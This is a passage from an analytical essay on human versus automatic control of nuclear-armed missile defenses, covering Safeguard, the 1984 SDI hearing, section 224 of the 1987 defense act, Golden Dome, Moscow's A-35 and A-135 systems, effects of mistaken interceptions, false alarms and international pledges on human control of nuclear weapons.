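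The president holds authority over American nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes a network of perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space that supports this authority. Because the Spartan and Sprint interceptors carried nuclear warheads, the president had to authorize firing them, either during an attack or in advance.

Declassified documents show a precedent for advance permission. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower authorized air defense commanders to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft if there was no time to ask. Because those weapons might explode over North America, his order is a closer parallel to Safeguard than any order to strike the Soviet Union. It also resembles the Soviet General Staff's 1963 manual, which let air defense commanders decide to use nuclear missiles. But Eisenhower was thinking of bombers, which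 take hours to arrive, and his order doesn't show what Richard Nixon or Gerald Ford allowed at Nekoma. The North American air defense command supervised Safeguard from Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Without the command's standing orders, we can't tell whether its commander had permission in advance or would have had to call the White House.

The president could hardly have authorized Sprint launches one at a time, because only seconds remained once a warhead was low enough for Sprint to intercept. To be useful, authorization for Sprint had to come earlier and cover the whole battle. With Spartan, there might have been a few minutes for a call, because the radars reached far out over the Arctic.

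The physicist Herbert York, the Pentagon's first director of defense research, said during the 1969 Safeguard debate that a missile defense needs a trigger light enough to fire within minutes of a surprise attack, perhaps after years of waiting, but stiff enough never to fire by accident. Designers can ease this conflict by putting the stiff trigger on nuclear release, which can require codes and several people, and the light one on the firing program that runs afterwards. The president then controls whether a nuclear battle starts but has almost no control over how the computers run it.

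This arrangement works best when a crisis gives some warning. In a surprise attack, even the inflexible part of the process has to be completed within minutes, and leaders must choose between delegating launch authority in advance and risking firing too late.

After release, Safeguard's computers had to assign the interceptors, time the launches and steer the missiles. Operators could watch for faults and may have been able to hold fire, but they had about as little time with Sprint as a Russian crew has with the 53T6. Their intended role is as uncertain as the release procedure.

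### The Senate hearing of April 1984

Ronald Reagan reopened the question on 23 March 1983, when he announced the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Lakoff and York (1989) wrote in *A Shield in Space?* that he decided on it without consulting his cabinet or having specialists in defense technology and strategy review it. They were firm critics of the program, but if they are right, this may explain why senators were still asking basic questions about command a year later.

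Part of the plan was to hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines were burning. A missile at that stage is bright and easy to find, and it hasn't yet released its warheads and decoys, so one shot can replace dozens. But an intercontinental missile's boost phase lasts only about three to five minutes, and the defense has to detect the launch and reach the missile in that time.

By a rough calculation, little of that time would be left for a decision. This example assumes, only to show the scale, that satellites need 45 seconds to detect a missile and establish its course, and that an orbiting interceptor must fly 800 kilometers at 6 kilometers a second, which takes 133 seconds. About two minutes remain if the missile's engines burn for 300 seconds, but only two seconds remain if they burn for 180, roughly the burn time of a solid-fuel missile like Minuteman. A laser would save most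 of the flight time, but it would have to destroy many missiles one after another, so it would also need to start early.

On 25 April 1984 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing, published as *Strategic defense and anti-satellite weapons* (1984). The exchange that made it famous is best known from newspaper accounts, often repeated by later writers. In these accounts, Robert Cooper, the head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, conceded that a boost-phase defense might have to fire before anyone could reach the president. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president, since it would always be available. Senator Joseph Biden worried that a mistaken shot could provoke the Soviet Union, and Cooper did not reassure him. The printed hearing is the authority for the exact wording, which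 the retellings may have sharpened.

If the accounts are right about the substance, the officials admitted less than the jokes suggest. A defense that fires without consulting the president could still involve a human decision. An officer watching the satellite data might approve firing, or the president might have enabled the system earlier in a crisis. The senators' questions also covered more than nuclear release, because most of the proposed weapons were not nuclear. One exception was the X-ray laser, which would have drawn its power from a nuclear explosion. Firing it would have required nuclear release within the same few minutes.

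### The law of 1987

Section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989*, which became law on 4 December 1987, forbids every federal agency to plan, fund or otherwise support the development of command and control systems that would let a strategic defense against ballistic missiles start firing in the boost or post-boost phase "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority." The post-boost phase is the short period after the main engines stop, when the upper part of the missile releases its warheads one by one.

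Section 224 is headed "SDI architecture to require human decision making," which sounds broader than the rule. The section doesn't cover intercepting warheads that are already coasting through space or falling through the atmosphere, so it doesn't apply to any interceptor that either country has deployed around a city or a missile field.

| Phase of the attacking missile's flight | Defenses that fire in this phase | Does section 224 apply? |
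|---|---|---|
| Boost | Space-based interceptors, lasers | Yes |
| Post-boost | Space-based interceptors, lasers | Yes |
| Coasting through space | Spartan, the Soviet 51T6, today's American interceptors in Alaska and California | No |
| Descent through the atmosphere | Sprint, the Soviet 53T6 | No |

If lack of time had been the only concern, Congress would have had as much reason to cover Sprint. Perhaps it was thinking only of the weapons in dispute at the time. But a boost-phase defense also has to fire before anyone can be sure where a missile is going, or even whether it is a weapon or a space launch. That uncertainty is a good reason to want a person involved.

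The word "affirmative" rules out a system that fires unless somebody objects. Soviet planners had rejected a similar arrangement for the early version of Perimeter. The person who decides doesn't have to be the president. Congress did not define the phrase, but a general would probably qualify, and perhaps a colonel on duty, if the Defense Department considered that level appropriate.

It is also unclear what the person has to decide. The law covers defenses that could "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire" on their own. A strict reading would require an engagement decision for each missile. A looser reading would allow an officer who saw that an attack was under way to give one order to open fire, after which the computers would choose the targets. The strict reading would make the defense nearly useless against a salvo of hundreds of missiles, so a program manager would surely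 prefer the looser one. The law does not say when the decision has to be made, so an even looser reading would allow an order given hours earlier in a crisis. That seems to stretch the text, because there would be nothing to fire at yet and the computer would still choose when to start firing.

The rule applies only to development. An agency that paid for a command system with a setting that let a weapon fire by itself would break it, but a commander who used that setting would not obviously do so. The rule contains no presidential exception, unlike the neighboring section 223, which lets the president permit certain transfers of military technology by certifying that they are in the national interest.

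### Whether the rule still stands

Section 224 is very probably still in force. A government compilation dated February 2025 prints it in full and marks section 222 of the same act as repealed. The notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* summarize section 224 in the past tense, saying it "prohibited" the government from supporting such systems, but they also use the past tense for section 223, which the compilation prints as current. The notes usually record when Congress has repealed a provision. A later copy of them, under the U.S. Code's *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget*, records the repeal of a neighboring provision on 18 December 2025 but lists no repeal of section 224.

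The rule probably didn't end with SDI, although its heading refers to the program. The sentence under the heading doesn't mention SDI and applies to any federal agency. Congress also could have dropped section 224 when it amended section 223 in December 1993, after both SDI and the Soviet Union were gone.

### Space-based interceptors since 2025

The rule matters again because the United States is trying to build the kind of weapon it covers. On 27 January 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept," as Aerospace America reported. The program is now called Golden Dome. According to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Calls for Interceptors in Space*, a 2017 law had already required such interceptors, but only if they were consistent with a review of missile defense policy, and Congress passed a firmer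 mandate in 2018.

The amended mandate calls for a space-based layer that can provide boost-phase defense as early as practicable. It includes a test bed for fire control, from detecting the target to intercepting it, but does not specify who decides to fire. This newer law probably does not override section 224, because courts are reluctant to find that one law has silently repealed another if an agency can obey both, and the Pentagon can build interceptors in space that wait for a human order.

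*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, traces the current plan to Brilliant Pebbles, an SDI project for small interceptors in orbit. Each would sit inside a satellite with its own sensors, so it could find and reach a missile without help from other satellites. Section 224 matters more for this design because the interceptor has no technical need to wait for a command from the ground. Its designers would have to add a command link that prevents it from attacking without permission, and make that link reliable enough to work in a war.

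According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the contractors developing the hardware have finished a first stage of design and component tests, and the program's head, General Michael Guetlein, expects all of them to go on to build prototypes. After that, they have to show that an interceptor works in space and then that it can operate with the rest of Golden Dome. The Pentagon has not yet decided whether to go into production, but Section 224 already applies to planning and funding the command system.

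Guetlein hopes to have a first version of that system in 2028, connecting sensors, interceptors and "decision-makers," according to the Reagan Foundation's *The End of Sanctuary*. So people will be on the network, but it isn't clear whether they will approve each shot, start the firing or only receive reports. The foundation also argues that modern threats are too fast and numerous for operators to handle without help from machines. Section 224 allows such help as long as a person decides whether to fire.

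The rule does not seem to have become prominent in the public debate over Golden Dome, though someone may well have raised it in a congressional office or among the Pentagon's lawyers. The rules for nuclear weapons would not replace it, because the planned interceptors would destroy missiles by hitting them rather than with nuclear warheads. Those rules include a policy statement that Congress adopted in December 2024, reproduced by CustomsMobile, which calls for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

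### How far the comparison reaches

American and Soviet engineers faced the same warhead speeds and the same difficulty with decoys. Safeguard and the dispute over SDI show that a system can fire automatically and still be under human authority. These American cases make it more plausible that an officer switches on the A-135's combat mode, but they can't show that Moscow chose this arrangement.

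Safeguard protected missile silos, which are hardened and spread out, so if an officer hesitated and a warhead got through, the United States might lose a few missiles. The A-35 and A-135 protected a capital where one warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people, so a Soviet commander had more reason to let the system fire at once. The leaders who would grant nuclear release might also be in Moscow and could die before answering. That argument for pre-delegation did not apply to the Safeguard site at Nekoma, which was more than 2,000 kilometers from Washington.

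An American president could delegate authority to a general, and Congress could publicly restrict how the Pentagon built its weapons. Soviet leaders answered to no such legislature and kept rules of this kind secret, so the lack of a published Soviet counterpart to section 224 is not evidence that computers were allowed to fire on their own. The A-35M's warheads were also kept in storage, which gave Soviet leaders physical control over them and may have made a written rule seem less necessary.

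Section 224 would not apply to the A-135 even if Russia had adopted it word for word, because the A-135 fires at warheads in the last part of their flight. If the section did apply, compliance would depend on how combat mode starts. If an officer saw the warning and then started the combat cycle, the system would satisfy the looser reading of the rule, even if the crew could do nothing afterwards. It would fail the strict reading, because nobody would approve the individual targets. If a signal from the warning network started the cycle without anyone's consent, the system would fail both readings.

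## What a mistaken interception could have caused

With the nuclear charges in storage, firing at a false target could not have caused a nuclear explosion. Even an armed missile might have destroyed itself in flight if the radar lost the target. If the charge exploded, the harm would have depended mainly on its power and altitude, both of which differed greatly between the A-35 and A-135 interceptors.

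### A megaton charge in space

According to published figures, the A-350 carried a warhead of 2 to 3 megatons and could reach an altitude of about 120 kilometers. The American energy regulator FERC says that people on the ground feel no blast, shock or radiation from an explosion above the atmosphere. There would be little local fallout, because the fireball would be too high to draw up soil. The radioactive debris would spread very widely before coming down.

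A lower interception would be more dangerous. A 2.5-megaton charge exploding at about 40 kilometers, the lower limit that CIA analysts had inferred, could burn bare skin on the ground directly below. If the charge gave off half its energy as light and heat, that skin would receive about six calories per square centimeter in clear weather.

The electromagnetic pulse would reach much farther. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which produces a radio pulse lasting about a millionth of a second. The explosion also disturbs the magnetic field, which produces a second, slower pulse that lasts a minute or more and drives currents through long cables, including buried ones.

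A mistaken interception would also have damaged satellites. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear device 400 kilometers above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. It damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to the American Physical Society (APS), and Meduza's *A risky venture* (2024) adds that the extra radiation lingered for years. Radiation trapped at Moscow's latitude would probably have faded sooner than it did over the tropics. But the satellites at risk would have included the Soviet Union's own early-warning satellites, which its leaders would have needed to tell whether an attack was really under way.

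The explosion could also blind the system's own radars, as the Union of Concerned Scientists warned, because it leaves a region of electrically charged air that absorbs and bends radio waves. After a mistaken shot, the crew might have been unable to check what they had fired at or to see a real warhead coming in behind the charged air.

### The tests of 1961 and 1962

Soviet scientists had measured some of these effects before the A-35 existed. The tests that Votintsev called Operation K were partly meant to find out how vulnerable early missile defenses were to nuclear explosions, according to the Outer Space Institute, a Canadian research group. Crews launched R-12 missiles with live warheads from Kapustin Yar toward the missile defense radars at Sary Shagan. Emanuelson's *Soviet Test 184*, the most detailed English account, reports that the missiles climbed to about 500 kilometers and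 that the warheads exploded on the way down, about 11 minutes after launch. Small rockets, timed to two of the explosions, carried instruments to 130 or 140 kilometers. The officers' families at the range had to stay in their apartments.

| Date | Yield | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1961 | 1.2 kilotons | 300 km |
| 27 October 1961 | 1.2 kilotons | 150 km (other lists have 180) |
| 22 October 1962 | 300 kilotons | 290 km |
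| 28 October 1962 | 300 kilotons | 150 km |
| 1 November 1962 | 300 kilotons | 59 km |

The 1961 explosions apparently did little damage on the ground, but the one on 22 October 1962 did a lot. *US-Russian meeting* (Seguine, 1995) records how two Russian military scientists, Vladimir Loborev and Valery Kondrat'ev, described it to American colleagues in California in February 1995. An overhead telephone line about 550 kilometers long failed. The Russians estimated the surge in the line at 1,500 to 3,400 amperes, partly from the state of its lightning protectors. *Response of long lines to nuclear high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP)* (Greetsai, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 1998) also attributes the failure to damaged protective devices. According to Emanuelson, the fast pulse triggered the surge protectors, and the slow pulse produced a current of only about four amperes that lasted long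 enough to melt the fuses.

A 1,000-kilometer cable buried 90 centimeters deep also shut down. Emanuelson calls it a power line but considers it impossibly long for one. Seguine's diagram groups it with the telecommunications lines, which would explain its length. The explosion also disabled a radar about 1,000 kilometers away and damaged radios at 600 kilometers. Military diesel generators failed too, in some cases well after the explosions, because the pulse had weakened the insulation in their windings.

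The most dramatic claim, that the pulse destroyed the power plant in Karaganda, comes from one line in Seguine's notes: "Destruction of power supply at Karaganda." The next sentence in the notes is about burned fuses. Emanuelson knows of several sources that report a fire at the plant but of no other evidence that it was destroyed, so it is safer to conclude only that the electrical equipment caught fire.

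The tests at 150 and 59 kilometers are the most relevant to the A-35, because the A-350's reported ceiling lies between those altitudes. When asked about other tests, Kondrat'ev said that explosions at lower altitudes had damaged communications lines in a similar way. After the explosion at 59 kilometers, a man near the Baikonur launch site, about 500 kilometers away, heard nothing on any band of his radio for almost an hour. Radars use shorter wavelengths and should recover sooner, but an hour without ordinary long-distance radio would have been a serious problem for officers trying to explain a mistake.

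An A-350 had seven to ten times the yield of the 1962 charges. Emanuelson estimates that the slow pulse grows roughly in proportion to yield, so power lines around Moscow could have suffered much more damage than those in Kazakhstan. The fast pulse's peak strength on the ground, however, does not closely follow yield, according to a study by the engineering firm Metatech for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, published by FERC (2020).

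### A small charge in the atmosphere

The 53T6 reportedly carries a warhead of about 10 kilotons and intercepts inside the atmosphere, at altitudes of 5 to 30 kilometers. The newer PRS-1M reaches more than 50 kilometers with a warhead of several kilotons, according to Air Recognition's *Moscow missile defense undergoes upgrade*, which summarizes a Russian press report.

If the warhead exploded at 30 kilometers, people below would see a flash and perhaps hear the explosion, but the blast would do little or no damage. An explosion at 5 kilometers would probably break windows. If a third of its energy were released as heat, the ground directly below would receive about one calorie per square centimeter, somewhat less than is needed for a mild burn. In July 1957 five American officers were unhurt when an air-defense warhead of about 2 kilotons exploded some 5.5 kilometers above them, though the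 53T6's charge is about five times as powerful. An airliner near the explosion would be in far more danger than anyone on the ground.

The fireball would be a few hundred meters across and would not touch the ground even at the lowest interception altitude, so heavy local fallout is unlikely. Rain could still wash some of the debris down on the region. The atmosphere would absorb most of the radiation that endangers satellites.

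The electromagnetic pulse is the hardest effect to judge. Business Insider's *Watch Russia test a nuclear-tipped missile interceptor* says it would cripple Moscow's electric grid. The Metatech study partly supports this, because there is no firm altitude below which the fast pulse disappears, and a small bomb can produce a strong one. But the pulse weakens at lower altitudes, and a 10-kiloton charge would produce little of the slow pulse that threatens large transformers. Rabinowitz argued in *Effect of the Fast Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse on the Electric Power Grid* that even a high-altitude pulse does no more harm to a grid than lightning and other natural events.

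However, modern chips are about a million times more sensitive to the fast pulse than the electronics of the early 1960s, according to The Space Review. A burst at 30 kilometers would also have a direct line of sight to the ground up to about 600 kilometers away, although the pulse would be much weaker at that distance. So a 53T6 exploding near its ceiling might well damage electronics across the Moscow region, but a long blackout of the whole grid seems less likely.

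Soviet tests should have provided better evidence. On 19 January 1957 a 10-kiloton missile warhead exploded at an altitude of 10.4 kilometers, and in September 1961 an anti-aircraft missile carried a nuclear charge to a target hanging from a balloon at 22.7 kilometers. The 1961 explosion was only about 30 kilometers from Volgograd. Emanuelson found no published data on its electromagnetic effects, but the Soviet Union may have kept any such effects secret.

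Radar blackout would be smaller and shorter than with an A-350. The Don-2N also works at a shorter wavelength than the A-35's Dunai radars, which helps it see through ionized air. But it is the A-135's main radar, so even a brief loss of part of its view would matter in a battle that lasts less than a minute. The computer might also fire a whole salvo at a false target if it mistook it for a complex ballistic target.

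Air Recognition's report concludes that even a low-yield nuclear explosion over the capital would be a disaster. This probably overstates the physical damage from one 53T6 at 30 kilometers. The conclusion is more convincing if "disaster" includes panic in a city of 13 million people who had just seen a nuclear explosion overhead, and uncertainty about what the government would do next.

### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

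On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation, judged the alarm false and reported this to the higher command post. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that such an alarm could in principle have started the chain of decisions leading to retaliation. Several more people would have had to agree before anyone launched a missile, although Petrov is often credited with preventing a nuclear war.

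The A-35M was on combat duty that night, and Votintsev commanded both the warning system and the missile defense. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone alerted the missile defense or switched it to combat mode. If its launchers held their usual dummy missiles, it could not have fired anyway.

Even a loaded A-35M would have had no target, because the satellites had misidentified something else as the heat of rocket engines and there were no warheads for the radars to detect. A false satellite warning can lead people to switch on a missile defense, but an interceptor also needs a radar track.

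In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a real rocket, a Black Brant that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Norway's coast to study the northern lights. Arms Control Wonk's *Russian Early Warning* (2013) reported that Anatoly Antonov, a Russian deputy defense minister, recalled in 2013 that the launch was mistaken for a possible attack. Again, no evidence has come to light that the Moscow defense was on alert. The A-135 was still in test mode and went on formal combat duty only on 1 December 1995. The rocket was also heading north toward Svalbard, so a computer's projection of its path would have given no grounds for assigning an interceptor to it.

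A missile defense is most likely to make a mistake when a radar shows something that appears to be falling toward the city, such as debris from a space launch. On 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet Mars probe broke up in orbit. An American radar in Alaska picked up the pieces, and the Americans briefly feared a Soviet attack. Two incidents in the Soviet Union's own systems involved no object in the sky. False ballistic targets appeared on the Dunai radar, and a simulated attack reached the air defense command post in 1978.

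### An explosion that could pass for an attack

Business Insider quotes the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who imagined a nuclear interceptor fired over Moscow at a flock of geese. Lewis doubted that the Russian command system would "understand it was one of their own or survive the EMP effects." His concern applies to any mistaken launch of a nuclear interceptor, though geese fly hundreds of times too slowly for a computer to mistake them for warheads.

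Soviet procedure made this worry more serious. As Podvig describes it, the leaders would first respond to an alarm with the preliminary command, which only readied the launch network. The General Staff then waited for positive confirmation of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. This guarded against false alarms, because a faulty satellite can't produce an explosion. But if a false alarm had also set off the missile defense, the interceptors' explosions could have supplied the confirmation.

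The backup system was vulnerable to the same error. Once the leaders had issued the preliminary command, a reserve command post could order retaliation if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. An interceptor's nuclear explosion above Moscow might have triggered that detection and disrupted communications at the same time.

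Retaliation was not automatic, and Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have responded to a single explosion, presumably because they would have considered it an accident. A mistaken salvo would have been harder to dismiss. The missile defense crew would have known that they had fired and could have reported it if the communication lines still worked. Sensors that placed the explosion tens of kilometers up would also have suggested an interceptor, though an attacker might explode a warhead that high to cause an electromagnetic pulse. The danger would have been greatest in a crisis, with the interceptors armed, the preliminary command already given and everyone expecting an attack.

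### When firing pays

A simple rule shows how sure someone should be before firing. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, B the net harm that firing avoids if it is, and C the harm of firing at nothing. On average, firing prevents pB of harm and causes (1 − p)C. It therefore pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (B + C)

If B is a hundred times C, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 percent, so someone who thinks the attack is 98 percent likely to be false should still fire. This isn't absurd when a real attack could destroy a city and a mistaken interception would cause one small explosion at 30 kilometers, and it is the best argument for a defense that fires readily.

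But this assumes that the defense works perfectly. The interceptors' explosions do harm C in a real attack too, so for B to be 100C, the attack must do 101C of harm when there is no defense. If the defense prevents a share f of that harm, the net benefit of firing is 101fC − C, and the threshold becomes 1/(101f). The threshold is about 10 percent if the defense prevents 10 percent of the harm, and almost 50 percent if it prevents 2 percent. If it prevents less than 1/101 of the harm, firing does more harm than good even when the attack is certain.

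This share differs from the share of warheads stopped. Destroying two of a hundred warheads aimed at Moscow might save hardly anyone, because the other 98 would still arrive. According to the 1985 Soviet memo translated in *Very modest expectations* (2012), the A-135 was expected to stop only one or two intercontinental missiles, so firing would have done little good against a full attack. It might have saved the city from a single missile launched by accident, which Air Recognition lists among the threats the A-135 was designed for. But a single missile on the screen is more likely to be a false alarm than an apparent mass attack is.

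The threshold also rises if others might take the explosion for an attack. Suppose this would cause a war with harm of 10,000C. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it adds 10C to the cost of a mistake. These figures are only for illustration:

| Case | B | Harm of a mistake | Fire if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect defense, no risk of wider war | 100C | C | 1% |
| Defense prevents 10% of the harm | 9.1C | C | 10% |
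| Defense prevents 2% of the harm | 1.02C | C | 50% |
| Perfect defense, 0.1% risk of wider war | 100C | 11C | 10% |
| Perfect defense, 1% risk of wider war | 100C | 101C | 50% |
| Prevents 10%, with 0.1% risk of wider war | 9.1C | 11C | 55% |

A conventional warhead would make a mistaken interception less harmful, which would also lower the threshold for launching an interceptor. The PRS-1M is accurate enough to carry a conventional warhead, according to Air Recognition, but work on the warhead stopped for lack of money.

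The value of p depends on the likelihood of an attack as well as on the radar. The Dunai radar at Kubinka originally produced about 17.5 false ballistic targets a year. If the chance of a real attack in a given year was 1 percent, and the radar was certain to detect it, a target that appeared on that radar alone had about a 0.06 percent chance of being real. After Tyurin's group made false targets ten times rarer, the chance was still only about 0.6 percent, below every threshold in the table. In a crisis with a 1 percent chance of attack on a single day, a target that appeared only on the improved radar would have had about a 68 percent chance of being real, above every threshold. The case for firing at an unconfirmed target would therefore have depended far more on how likely the leaders thought war was that day than on anything the computer could measure.

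## What the case implies for delegating lethal decisions

Judging how likely war is on a given day takes political knowledge as well as radar data, which is one reason governments keep promising that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Moscow defenses do not fit those promises neatly because, on the most plausible reading of the evidence, a person starts the battle and computers then fire the nuclear weapons. The case can be cited as a precedent for giving machines more authority or as a warning against it.

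### A precedent for automatic nuclear fire

If Khodarenok is right that nobody can interfere once the combat cycle begins, Russia has long had a weapon that would use nuclear charges against targets no person had approved. A supporter of delegation could argue that a state broke the supposed taboo decades ago and that no disaster followed.

In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Su, Wan and colleagues mention a common belief that no autonomous nuclear system is in operation yet. They discuss delivery vehicles such as Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is reportedly developing, but not interceptors. An armed A-135 in combat mode might already count as an autonomous nuclear system in operation.

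The safety record is weak evidence that the risk is low. If a failure has never happened in T years of operation, the record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/T a year. The A-135 has been in service for 31 years. Even if it had been armed and in combat mode the whole time, the absence of an accidental nuclear launch would be compatible with a risk of almost 10 percent a year. If the warheads were in storage throughout, T is zero and the record provides no evidence about the risk.

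Soviet planners also set a precedent for refusing automation when they rejected the automatic version of Perimeter, the backup nuclear retaliation system. If they rejected it because a mistake would have destroyed foreign cities, the A-135 is a precedent for automatic defense but not for automatic nuclear use in general.

Conventional defenses are a better precedent. For decades, warships have carried guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves. Crews have switched them on in dangerous waters, so the guns have an operating record, including mistakes that investigators could study.

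### The limits on the delegation

A Russian officer justifying the A-135 could point out how little people delegate to its computer. The computer may fire only at unmanned objects falling toward one region, in an extreme crisis, after people have armed the missiles and switched the system on.

These limits resemble what many governments ask for. As Su and colleagues summarize a 2024 report by the UN secretary-general, the operators of an autonomous weapon should be able to restrict its targets, area, duration and scale of use, change its mission, and interrupt it or turn it off. The Moscow system does well on targets and area but less well on duration, because a crisis could keep it in combat mode for weeks. If the switches are blocked, it fails the requirement that operators be able to interrupt it. It would also fail the standard that the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed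 in 2015, under which people keep significant control over selecting and attacking targets.

Restricting an autonomous weapon to a fixed area is usually meant to keep civilians away from it, as with a ship's gun on the open sea. The restriction is less reassuring in Moscow's case because it ensures that the weapon will go off above or near the capital.

Limiting automatic engagement to unmanned targets also depends on the computer's ability to recognize them. This is a much smaller problem than it would be for an air defense system, because few crewed vehicles fall toward Moscow at 7 kilometers a second. A crewed spacecraft returning far off course would be a rare exception.

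Even if all these limits work, the argument doesn't apply to most of the weapons now in dispute. A drone hunting soldiers in a town attacks people in a place full of other people, and may do so on an ordinary day of a long war. Only the enabling decision would be the same. The Moscow case supports automatic conventional defenses against missiles much more strongly, and many critics of autonomous weapons already accept those.

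### A decision made under alarm

The argument for narrow delegation depends heavily on the person who switches the system on. But if that person acts during an alarm, their information comes from the same satellites and radars that feed the computer. An officer who sees "missile attack" on a screen and turns on combat mode may therefore add little more than a delay.

How much an officer reduces the risk of mistaken activation depends on how many false alarms he or she would reject. In a hypothetical example, an officer with information from another source might reject nine in ten, which would cut mistaken activations to a tenth. An officer who trusts the screen might reject only one in twenty, which would barely reduce the risk. The same job description could produce either result.

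The American lieutenant general Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that people tend to trust machines too much, especially when they are short of time, under extreme stress and faced with ambiguous information. The duty officer in a missile attack would face all three conditions.

An accident in the Iraq War shows how this can happen even when a person approves the individual target. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, longer than anyone would have in the A-135's late layer, and they accepted the classification. British investigators found that the army had trained the soldiers to react quickly and trust the system.

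Stanislav Petrov's case shows that a person can add something useful even without any extra data, provided there is time to think and the alarm looks odd. He doubted the satellites' report of five missiles partly because his knowledge of war led him to expect far more in a real American attack. A false alarm that showed hundreds of missiles might have been much harder to reject.

Leaders could avoid depending on the sensors by enabling the system earlier, when a crisis is building but nobody has launched anything. They could then rely on diplomacy and intelligence, and take a day to debate the decision. But they would have no evidence about a particular attack, and the computer would later act on a radar track they had never seen. If they waited for an actual alarm, they would have almost no time to question it. The A-135 might combine early and late decisions, with an early order to mate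 the warheads and a late order to start combat mode. This seems the best arrangement available, though the person making the final check would still have little time.

Other countries may have even less time. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that in May 2025 the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming Indian BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. They see this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to speed up its response with AI.

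AI could also weaken the decision to switch on the A-135 without changing its firing program. Shanahan thinks leaders may not know that AI has shaped the intelligence they receive. If the Russian warning center used AI to filter satellite images, for example, an officer could switch on the system in good faith after seeing only the images the filter had passed.

Su and colleagues add that there have been too few nuclear crises to train such a system well. The A-135's programmers had a similar problem, since nobody has ever fought the battle they were writing for. But they could read their rules line by line, which is not possible with a large neural network.

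### Aiming at an object and harming people

Many proposed rules are stricter about weapons that attack people than about those that attack objects. The distinction makes sense for a gun that shoots at missiles, but it works badly for a nuclear-armed interceptor, which can harm people on the ground while destroying an unmanned target. Who gets hurt is surely what matters morally, and the type of target is only a rough guide to that.

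One reply is that the warhead would do far more harm if it got through. This is convincing when the attack is real and the interceptor works, but the comparison also has to include mistaken launches. The argument is much stronger for the 53T6's small charge than for the A-35's megaton-class one.

Designers can build some of this weighing into the program, for instance by forbidding interceptions below a certain altitude to limit the harm from each explosion. A rule for whether a tenth explosion is worthwhile after nine is much harder to write, because the answer depends on how many warheads have got through and what is left to protect. A commander might not judge this well either, particularly in a few seconds.

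The interceptors can also harm people they were never meant to protect. A government can claim some right to expose its own capital to a small danger to avoid a huge one, but it has less right to risk other countries' satellites, or to risk a war because somebody misreads an interceptor's explosion.

### What the nuclear states have promised

On 29 July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a working paper to a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing ..." Shanahan notes that the pledge doesn't mention AI. It is broader as a result, covering a program from the 1970s as much as a neural network.

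How this applies to nuclear interceptors depends on the meaning of "executing". Launching one carries out a decision to use nuclear weapons, so on a strict reading a person has to take part in every launch. A looser reading would allow a crew to start the program and watch. None of the three countries has nuclear interceptors today, so they haven't had to choose between these readings.

The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022 has similar wording about keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues contrast this with the Pentagon's lower standard of human judgment for conventional weapons.

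The US-Chinese statement is narrower. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." A leader who grants nuclear release has made that decision, so the statement's wording is satisfied even if the computers then choose the targets and the moments of launch. Russia joined neither this statement nor the 2022 pledge and is not bound by them.

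The original draft of an American-led declaration on military AI also included the sentence about human control, but it was dropped from the final version of November 2023. According to Su and colleagues, officials from countries without nuclear weapons had objected privately that the principle might seem to legitimize nuclear use as long as a human ordered it.

### The UN votes

The UN General Assembly took up the subject for the first time in 2025. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations press service lists Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine states that voted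 against.

Their reasons differed. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, explain that Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Britain, France and the United States complained that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. China abstained for similar reasons, and India and Pakistan also abstained. The three Western powers had largely accepted the demand for human control in 2022, so their votes against the text suggest that they objected more to the forum and the rest of the text than to the principle of human control.

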